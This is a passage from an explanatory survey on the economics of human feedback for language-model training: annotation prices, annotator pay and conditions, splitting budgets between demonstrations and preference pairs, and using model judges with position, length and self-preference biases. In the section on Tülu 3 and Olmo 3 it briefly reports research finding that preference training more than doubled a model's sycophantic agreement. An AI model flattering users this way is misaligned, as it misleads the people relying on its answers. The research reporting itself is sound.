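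The price figures for demonstrations are older. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) cites a 2021 estimate by Kiela and colleagues of $0.50 to $1.00 per example, excluding the cost of task design and the annotation interface. That may be enough for a sentence or two from a crowd worker, but not for a careful answer. Annotators in the onPanda study spent an average of 711 seconds editing a model's draft by hand, which would cost about $7 at $35 an hour.

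Researchers rarely publish a separate price for critiques. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their 2023 data and evaluations, so a comparison, a critique and a written summary together cost at most $8 per post. Estimated from hourly pay, a five-minute critique costs about $3 at $35 an hour and $12.50 at $150 an hour.

| Feedback | Price per item | Date | Source | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
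| Short demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 | 2021 | Kiela and colleagues, cited in *Unnatural Instructions* | Task design, interface |
| Comparison or rating | $0.17 on average | 2023 | Bansal and colleagues | Guidelines, repeat labels |
| Comparison | $0.67 | 2023 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Annotator training, expert rates |
| Comparison | $0.36 | 2024 | *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | Guidelines, review |
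| Comparison by three people | About $0.90 | 2024 | *HRLAIF* | Not itemized |
| Comparison with help from models | $0.10–$0.70 | 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Researchers' unpaid labels |
| Preference example | $1.30–$1.55 | 2022 pay | Banerjee and colleagues | Everything except annotators' pay |
| Score from a writing expert | $1.11 | 2026 | *RAVEL* | Second score, final check |
| Lawyer's comparison or rubric score | $16 on average | 2026 | Yang and colleagues | Recruitment, writing the rubrics |
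| Critique, comparison and summary | At most $8 together | 2023 | Scheurer and colleagues | Researchers' own time |
| Clinical rubric | $29.50 | 2026 | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Recruitment, vendor margin |
| Professional task with a rubric | $1,000–$2,000 | 2025 hours, at $100 an hour | *ProfBench* | Review, vendor margin |

Few papers report the platform's fee separately from the annotators' wages, but *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) does. It reports £234 in wages for labeling TikTok comments for hate speech, plus a £77.92 fee to the platform Prolific, equal to a third of the wages. Even with the fee, each of these simple labels cost only $0.083.

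### Advertised pay in late 2026

Most of these prices date from before the current demand for specialists, so hourly pay is a better basis for a new budget. On December 5, 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. For programming work, *AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gave a median of $60.

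The platform often affects pay as much as the profession does. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertise for similar work.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

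Some of these gaps exist because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports even higher individual offers, with advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics.

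None of these figures shows what annotators actually earn. A job advertised at $150 an hour may provide two hours of work or two hundred. AITraining.jobs can also earn commissions when people sign up through its links.

### A worked estimate

A developer can estimate the cost of a usable preference pair from five numbers:

$$\text{cost per usable pair} = \frac{w \times (t/60) \times k \times (1 + f)}{1 - d}$$

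Here *w* is hourly pay, *t* is the number of minutes per label, *k* is the number of labels per pair, *f* is the platform's fee as a share of pay, and *d* is the share of pairs that the developer discards.

The low end of the typical advertised pay range can stand for a general annotator and the high end for a specialist. Five minutes per label is the top of the Skywork range and a little less than the seven minutes that CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed to compare two long responses. The fifteen minutes for a specialist is an assumption. Three labels per pair and a loss of about 30% match NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference project. The fee is one third, which is what Prolific charges.

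| | General annotator | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay per hour | $35 | $150 |
| Minutes per label | 5 | 15 |
| Pay for one label | $2.92 | $37.50 |
| Pay for three labels | $8.75 | $112.50 |
| Per usable pair, with 30% discarded | $12.50 | $161 |
| With the platform's fee | $17 | $214 |

A single label from a general annotator costs more than four times the 2023 estimate of $0.67, because the estimate here is based on higher pay and longer responses. Quality control raises the price even more, since buying three labels per pair and discarding 30% of the pairs multiplies it by 4.3. A developer who accepted one label per pair and kept every pair would pay about $4 per pair for a general annotator and $50 for a specialist.

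The specialist estimate is less certain because it depends heavily on reading time. If each label took an hour, which is still less than the professionals in *GDPval* needed, the price would be about $860. Prices also depend on location. At the $12 an hour that some platforms advertise, a pair from a general annotator would cost about $6.

Both estimates omit pay for the developer's staff, who write the guidelines, answer annotators' questions and inspect samples. A vendor that recruits and supervises annotators may also charge more than Prolific, where researchers do much of that work themselves.

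### A contract for half a million dollars

Companies usually buy preference data in bulk. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, with the data delivered in several batches. After signing, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for each task. They narrow the goals and methods during the early batches, and the buyer discards much of the data from those batches. Larger contracts vary widely.

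At the prices in the worked estimate, $500,000 would buy about 30,000 usable pairs from general annotators or 2,300 from specialists. For comparison, InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. If the buyer spent the first fifth of the money on batches it later discarded, the general annotators would supply only 24,000 usable pairs, and the price per usable pair would rise from about $17 to $21.

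A small pilot could catch some misunderstandings before they spoil a large batch, but not every team can arrange one. According to Lambert, vendors have too few annotators to meet demand and favor customers with large budgets and well-known names. Contracts often restrict buyers from releasing the data, which helps explain why so few companies have published theirs. A team also needs a working training process before it buys, or it cannot make full use of the data. Lambert says companies have spent millions of dollars on human data and wasted part of it.

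### Labels compared with compute

Training InstructGPT on feedback took far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Training stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| SFT | 4.9 |
| PPO with the pretraining mix | 60 |
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |

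Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT and PPO together used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. They also say that collecting the data and running all the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent training GPT-3. They do not give a separate price for the labels.

Labeling accounts for most of the cost when a team adapts an existing model. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. Having people annotate those examples at $0.50 to $1.00 each would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Repeating the training a hundred times to find better settings would cost about $175.

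Comparing the cost of human data with the cost of computing is much harder for companies that build the largest models. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that the 2024 revenue of labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor was 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

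The two figures in that ratio differ greatly in scope. The compute figure includes only the final training run of each model, not failed runs, smaller experiments or the cost of building data centers. The revenue figure covers the labeling companies' whole business, including work for customers who trained none of those six models. The ratio therefore supports the claim that labels can cost more than a final training run, but not that AI companies spend more on labels than on computing.

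Zhu and Kang also give figures for two models. One is MiniMax-M1, which cost about $500,000 in training compute and used roughly 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning. They assume a person would charge $100 to label each example, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. At the $17 estimated above for a general annotator's pair, the ratio would be about 5. Both ratios use estimated prices because MiniMax's developers did not publish their labeling costs.

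Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that companies spend much more on researchers, and especially on computing for experiments, than on experts who label or write data. He estimated that capping each company's spending on these experts at about $100 million a year would slow AI progress by less than 25%. In his view, most labeling requires good general judgment more than expertise beyond the model's own, and AI systems can increasingly produce the data themselves. He added that models keep improving in mathematics and computer security even though companies do not seem to hire large numbers of specialists to label data in those fields. The 25% figure is a personal judgment, but his distinction between the price of data and the cost of research into better data is useful, because comparing data prices with the cost of final training runs leaves out that research.

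Company accounts are a better test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, divided three companies' expenses into broad categories, shown below in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving users | Staff | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900, including everything else | — |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 |
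| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 |

Purchased labels presumably fall under "everything else". If so, they cost less than research and training compute at all three companies, even if they made up that whole category. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from their stock market listing documents. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they rest on press reports of the company's projections and on Epoch AI's assumption that all the money reported for training models went on computing.

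Direct estimates of spending on labels are less reliable. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, attributes to *Time* magazine an estimate that each major AI company spends about $1 billion a year on them. If that were right for Anthropic, labels would have cost about a quarter as much as its research and training compute in 2025.

Spending on human data has since grown. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That would be about $1.5 billion over a full year, before Mercor's margin. Zhu and Kang cite revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024. Mercor's payments cover work for many customers, so they don't measure any one company's spending.

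Labels are therefore likely to be the main expense for a small team that starts from an existing model. For a company that develops its own large models, the accounts support Greenblatt's view that computing costs considerably more than labeling.

### Costs borne by annotators

High hourly rates do not guarantee a steady income. Mercor's $4 million a day averages about $133 per contractor, less than three hours' work at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Pay varies widely between contractors, but the average suggests that many work part-time or go without work on some days.

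凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to AI and then found a job through Mercor advertised at $45 an hour and up. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on the project wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took hours, and nobody told the workers which company's model they were training.

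Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Mercor's next offer came with a training call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because she was afraid of losing that work too. Her experience cannot show how common this is, but Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes insecure work among lawyers, bankers and programmers who train models, some for $150 an hour or more.

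Pay is much lower in some places. Across all countries, AITraining.jobs found one platform advertising a median of $12 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and another advertising $300. Living costs also differ between countries, so the gap in living standards may be smaller than the gap in pay, but a company can still cut its labeling costs sharply by moving the work to a country where people will accept less.

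Some annotators also have to read or write disturbing text, because a model cannot learn to recognize abuse or refuse harmful requests without examples of them. Annotators on Prolific read hateful comments for £9 an hour, or about $12. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. Advertised pay for testing models with harmful requests is now much higher in the United States, with a median of $90 an hour on AITraining.jobs, but people elsewhere do similar work for far less.

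## Combining demonstrations and preference data within one budget

A developer with a fixed budget for human data must split it between demonstrations, which are used for SFT, and preference data. The two spending decisions are linked because the model learns more from comparisons once SFT has made its responses worth comparing.

### Why SFT comes first

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations before comparisons, and developers usually still follow that order. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of answering a request acceptably, because it usually rambles or continues the question. An annotator who compares two of its responses sees at least one acceptable answer about 2% of the time. If SFT on demonstrations raises the model's chance to 40%, that figure becomes 64%. Without SFT, the annotator would spend nearly all their paid time comparing two unacceptable responses.

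Reinforcement learning has the same problem. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt on which every response fails. With eight responses per prompt, all eight would fail 92% of the time for the base model and less than 2% of the time after SFT.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has published its training data and the model from each stage for two series of models. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own. One version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before answering. Both teams used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

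| Training data | Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 939,344 (76%) | 2,268,468 (88%) |
| Preference pairs | 271,409 (22%) | 200,000 (8%) |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 29,946 (2%) | 104,869 (4%) |

These shares are a poor guide to spending on people, because models produced most of the data. Tülu 3's SFT set includes the 9,500 human-written No Robots examples and some other human answers, but models such as GPT-4o wrote most of the rest. GPT-4o also supplied most of the preference labels, by rating four responses to each prompt. For Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response. Nobody judged these pairs, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better.

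The scores after each stage of Tülu 3 show what the stages contributed:

| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

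DPO's largest effect was on AlpacaEval 2, the main test of open-ended chat. A model labeled most of the training pairs and another model graded that test, so part of the gain may reflect biases the two models share. Reinforcement learning helped most in math, where a program could check the answers.

Lambert and colleagues also removed parts of the SFT data to see what each contributed. Without conversations from real ChatGPT users, the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, and without the math data its GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Demonstrations therefore helped most with the kinds of requests they covered.

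Adding preference pairs with new prompts brought an overall gain, but expanding a set of 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more responses to the same prompts did not. A team paying for comparisons should therefore spread them over many prompts before buying a second pair for any of them.

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the DPO stage was necessary. On ten benchmarks with checkable answers, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after SFT. Adding only DPO raised this to 72.7, only reinforcement learning to 71.9, and both to 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

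In another test, more SFT on the chosen responses lowered an early version's average from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a much worse one, raised it to 72.9. The chosen responses were probably weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them made the model worse, but it could still learn from the contrast within each pair. Preference data can therefore keep improving a model after the available demonstrations have stopped helping.

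Average scores can hide the damage that preference training does. Tülu 3's safety score fell by about 6 points during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning.

### Dividing up to 20,000 examples

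In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter studied how to divide a limited data budget between demonstrations and preference data, using more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget to demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The rest went to preference pairs, mostly for DPO, and a check with KTO gave similar results.

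They trained and tested one skill at a time:

| Task | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posters' own summaries | People's comparisons of summaries | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated responses in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | Highest- and lowest-rated responses in the same datasets | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
| Instruction following | Model-written answers from Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 pairs whose rejected answer was written for a looser version of the prompt | IFEval |
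| School math | GPT-4o's solutions, checked for correctness | Pairs scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K |

SFT alone gave the best results below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, the best share for preference data grew, and one demonstration to every three preference pairs often did best. In several cases, a well-divided budget beat a badly divided one two to five times its size. In math, however, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

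Models trained on 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations for SFT and 3,750 preference pairs) performed about as well on summarization, helpfulness and math as models trained on 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). Since the larger set had more of both, the result mainly shows that most of its demonstrations added little. It cannot show how much an extra preference pair improves performance.

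Too much SFT may also limit how much preference training can improve the model. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xinran Li and colleagues on when to stop SFT before reinforcement learning. In that study, choosing the stopping point by the variety of the model's responses gave better final results than choosing it by the model's score.

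### Preference training without SFT

Spending the whole budget on preference data worked badly. Running DPO directly on a base model barely improved the smaller models at any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in math.

The researchers then fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. Using under 10% of the budget for SFT was enough to raise scores on math benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The benefit for instruction following grew more gradually.

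In one test question, two pairs of heels, one costing $33 and the other twice as much, together cost $5 less than a pair of boots, and the model had to find the price of the boots. The base model answered $200 without any working. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote numbered steps but got stuck repeating one of them. After SFT on 1,000 solutions, it laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After SFT on 1,000 solutions followed by DPO on 9,000 pairs, it reached the right answer, $104.

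*Balancing the Budget* attributes the failure to the distance between the base model's usual outputs and the required step-by-step format. DPO discourages the policy from moving far from its reference model, here the base model. Suppose β is 0.1 and a step-by-step solution earns 0.4 more reward than a bare answer. The formula for the best policy, given earlier, then multiplies the odds of a step-by-step solution by *e*⁴, or about 55. If the base model writes such solutions 0.1% of the time, the best policy writes them only 5% of the time. If SFT has first raised the rate to 50%, the same reward difference raises it to 98%.

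If this explanation is right, a smaller β should help a lot, since it weakens the pull of the reference model. In the experiment it improved math scores only slightly, so there is probably another cause. The responses in the math pairs came from a model that the researchers had already trained on 1,000 solutions, so both responses in a pair often used the step-by-step format. DPO learns from the difference between two responses and learns little from what they share.

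A team with no demonstrations could not have produced those pairs and would have had to compare the base model's own responses instead. The experiment therefore probably makes preference training without SFT look better than it would be in practice.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern with reinforcement learning in predicting what proteins do. With 20,000 examples, accuracy (from 0 to 1) was 0.77 for reinforcement learning alone and 0.28 for SFT alone. Using 20% of the examples for SFT and the rest for reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 0.95. This task has checkable answers, and skipping SFT may hurt less in open-ended work, as it did for instruction following.

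Some base models need fewer demonstrations because their pretraining data already included similar text. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked reasoning to a late stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, and trained some versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A team can cheaply check whether its own base model needs fewer demonstrations by sampling a few hundred answers from it before paying anyone to write more.

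### How precise the split needs to be

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, up to 14 billion parameters, and asked how far a team could stray from the best split without losing much. For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best score covered 55–75% of the possible range. This acceptable range generally widened with larger models. It also widened in math when they assumed that a demonstration cost up to ten times as much as a comparison.

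A 10% tolerance is generous, though. On the helpfulness task, one 7-billion-parameter model scored about 2.0 before any training and 2.3 at best afterwards. A split could therefore pass with a score of 2.07, which is less than a quarter of the possible gain. The tests were also weak measures of open-ended quality. Wang and colleagues used an old, small reward model for helpfulness and ROUGE for summaries, although Stiennon and colleagues had found that training for ROUGE produced summaries people liked less.

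The main analysis excludes budgets below 5,000 examples because the results there were noisy and sometimes got worse with more data. The finding that SFT alone works best below 1,000 examples comes from that range, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To choose a split, they recommend training the smallest model in a family on five splits, from no SFT to all SFT, and using the middle of the acceptable range for the larger model. In their data, this brought the larger model within 5% of its best score 94.3% of the time. The computing is cheap, but the data may be expensive, because testing both extremes takes one full budget of demonstrations and another of preference pairs. A team buying human data would have to pay for both, though it could run the test on public data for a similar task instead.

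### Splitting $10,000

*Balancing the Budget* measures most of its budgets in examples, which a developer has to convert to dollars. Suppose a comparison costs $0.67 and a demonstration costs twice as much, $1.34. A developer with $10,000 who spends a quarter of it on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons can buy about 1,900 demonstrations and 11,200 comparisons. This many examples is well above the range in which SFT alone did best.

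Those prices are far below what the pay rates advertised in late 2026 imply. The table below uses the pay, platform fee and comparison times from the earlier estimate, with one label per pair. The writing times, 20 minutes for a general annotator and an hour for a specialist, are assumptions.

| Prices | Demonstration | Comparison | Demonstrations for $2,500 | Comparisons for $7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
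| Older published estimates | $1.34 | $0.67 | 1,900 | 11,200 |
| General annotator, 2026 | $16 | $4 | 160 | 1,900 |
| Specialist, 2026 | $200 | $50 | 12 | 150 |

The specialist budget buys only about 160 items in total. At that size, the study's results support spending it all on demonstrations, which would buy 50. Fifty examples cannot cover a whole profession, but they may be enough to fix a specific weakness. In *LIMA*, adding 30 dialogues to the training data greatly improved the model's conversations.

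A quarter of the money is also different from a quarter of the examples. In the first row of the table, demonstrations take 25% of the money but make up only 14% of the items. If *f* is the share of examples that should be demonstrations, and a demonstration costs *c* times as much as a comparison, the share of money to spend on demonstrations is:

$$\text{share of money} = \frac{f c}{f c + 1 - f}$$

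To make a quarter of its examples demonstrations, a developer would spend 25% of its budget on them if a demonstration costs the same as a preference example, 40% if it costs twice as much, and 57% if it costs four times as much. When demonstrations cost more, a team that spends only a quarter of its budget on them will end up with a smaller share of demonstrations than the experiments used.

### What a demonstration costs relative to a comparison

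*Balancing the Budget* assumes that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. It bases this on a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example, from a paper about building benchmarks, and on the $0.67 list price for a comparison, but those figures give a ratio between 0.75 and 1.5. Neither price is for a long, careful answer to an open-ended request.

For professional work, the ratio could be much higher. In *GDPval*, experts took several times as long to do a task as to compare two pieces of work. But quality control can lower the ratio. With repeat labels and discarded pairs included, the earlier estimates were $17 per usable pair from general annotators and $214 from specialists, each about the same as one unreviewed demonstration from the same group. Reviewing the demonstrations would raise their price too. A team should therefore compare the cost of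 a finished example of each kind, including checks and rejected work.

The researchers also simulated other cost ratios for math and instruction following, in which a demonstration cost between one-fifth and ten times as much as a comparison. In most cases, putting more money into preference data after some initial SFT was still worthwhile. However, they priced a comparison at about a tenth of a cent, so even $10 bought thousands of them. The conclusion may not hold for a budget that buys only 150 comparisons.

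The choice of training data also limits the results. Almost none of the SFT examples came from people paid to write careful answers. Reddit users wrote the summaries of their own posts, and models wrote most of the other examples. With better demonstrations, the models might have kept improving for longer, which would justify spending a larger share of the budget on SFT.

The study probably underestimated the value of comparisons because it used offline methods. DPO and KTO learned only from responses collected before training, while fresh responses scored by a reward model worked considerably better in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues tested GRPO and found similarly wide ranges of acceptable splits. But for most tasks they used the test's own scoring method as the reward, which avoids the errors of a reward model trained on a limited number of human labels.

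Finally, both studies start from base models, whereas a small team will more often adapt a model that has already been instruction-tuned. Someone else has then paid for the first few thousand demonstrations, so the team can spend more of its budget on comparisons and buy demonstrations only for requests that the model rarely answers acceptably. Corrections are worth considering for those requests because they supply data for both stages. Buying in batches also helps, since the team can test the model after each batch and decide what to buy next.

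## Replacing human labels with model judgments

A language model can judge a preference pair for about a cent, compared with the $4 estimated above for one label from a general annotator. A team could therefore have a model label every pair it generates and save its annotators for the pairs that models judge badly.

### How a judge labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues describe a simple version of the method. The prompt explains the task, may include solved examples, presents a request with two numbered responses, and asks which is better. The researchers then read the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1.

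The order of the responses can affect the judge's preference, so the researchers ask it twice, swapping the responses the second time, and average the two probabilities. Suppose the judge gives response A a 0.7 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The reward model then trains on the average, 0.55, instead of a plain win for A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.55 corresponds to a score difference of only 0.2, so the reward model learns to score the two responses almost equally.

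*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a stricter rule. A response wins only if the judge picks it in both presentation orders, and otherwise the pair is recorded as a tie. In the example, the judge picks whichever response comes first, so the pair is a tie and can't be used for DPO training.

Developers can also ask a model to judge the same pair of responses many times. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts on each pair from Qwen-3-32B, with the responses in random order, and labeled the majority's choice as the chosen response. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair matched the majority for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries.

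Repeated votes remove random variation, but they can make a consistent bias worse. If a judge picks the wrong response 60% of the time because it is longer, the majority of 32 votes will be wrong more than 80% of the time. Votes are also the main expense. Banerjee and colleagues spent about $16 generating their helpfulness data and $1,053 judging it.

More votes may not help. Lee and colleagues found that asking the judge to explain its reasoning first raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, but that averaging over several sampled explanations lowered agreement. A team could check whether four votes do as well as 32 on a few hundred human-labeled pairs.

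### Biases toward order, length and familiar text

*Position bias* is the easiest bias to measure. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

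Lee and colleagues found less position bias in larger models. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position twice on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. DeepSeek-V3.1 is much larger than GPT-OSS-120b, so size alone evidently does not solve the problem. The direction of the bias also varies. When the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position twice, it usually favored the first response, while the smaller ones favored the second.

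Asking in both orders cancels position bias but does not correct a preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that most favored longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. All five usually chose the longer response when the shorter one had been cut off. They differed when the extra text was filler, which Claude and GPT-4o penalized. A length correction that suits one judge could therefore make another's labels worse.

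Judges may also favor their own writing, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that this may happen partly because judges favor text they can easily predict. If so, using a judge from a different model family would not fully solve the problem. The judge could still favor the more predictable of two responses, even when the same model wrote both, and training on its labels could make a model's writing blander.

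### The first direct comparison

Training on model judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2022 with a reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences, but they did not compare the two kinds of label. Lee and colleagues compared them in 2023. They had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel existing pairs of responses, then trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning on either the AI labels or the original human ones. People then judged the results.

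| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on summaries and helpful dialogue, people liked the model trained on human labels and the one trained on model-generated labels about equally. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

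The AI labels were less accurate than these results suggest. Reward models trained on them correctly predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time for summaries and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for reward models trained on human labels. The best AI labels for summaries matched human labels 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% rate at which people agree with each other, but the 78% covers only summary pairs on which the annotator was highly confident, which are easier to judge.

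Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. During training, a small PaLM 2 model rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length) to those from a model trained with a reward model, which had itself been trained on the same small judge's judgments. This is probably because the general-purpose judge, unlike the reward model, was not trained on an earlier policy's responses.

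Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The comparison used the same number of each, so it did not show how the two would compare at equal cost.

### Equal budgets

Banerjee and colleagues studied that question in November 2026 by training three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) with SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO on the pairs. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played a user with a randomly assigned persona and wrote a short conversation or a Reddit-style post. The same model then wrote two candidate replies or summaries, and the Qwen judge picked one.

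The human data came from HelpSteer3 and other public datasets for helpfulness, and from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers assumed that each human example cost $1.30 and calculated that each synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. At those prices, $100 bought 76 human examples, about 9,800 synthetic conversations, or about 5,200 synthetic summary pairs.

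Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and then the gains leveled off. Adding more data could even make a model worse. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Models trained on up to $1,000 of human-labeled HelpSteer3 data stayed close to their untrained level on helpfulness. With $13,000 of this data, or 10,000 examples, Llama and Qwen did better than their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data did not match synthetic data at any amount tested. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data.

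Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, and it needed thousands of human comparisons just to get back to where it started:

| Human summary pairs | Assumed cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

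Mixing human and synthetic data almost always gave worse results than using the better of the two alone, on a $13,000 budget with 95–99% spent on human data. With the mixtures, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52–56%, lower than with either source alone. Even when 95% of the budget went to human data, the helpfulness set had only 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones. The experiment tested pooling the data in bulk, so it cannot show whether a few well-chosen human labels would improve the synthetic ones.

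### Reddit votes as human preferences

The worst human source was the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit votes. A comment counts as preferred over an earlier comment on the same post if it has a higher score. In all three families, models did worse on helpfulness after training on SHP than before.

Banerjee and colleagues tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, only one pair per post, and only pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's score. None of these filters closed the gap, and the team concludes that the votes are probably the problem, since people also upvote jokes and comments that many others have seen.

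The comments may be as much a part of the problem as the votes. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and, after adjusting for length, saw no meaningful improvement with either human or AI labels. If the votes were the only problem, replacing them with a model's judgments should have helped. Forum comments are also poor examples for SFT because they teach the model to write like a forum user instead of an assistant.

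### How much the equal-budget result shows

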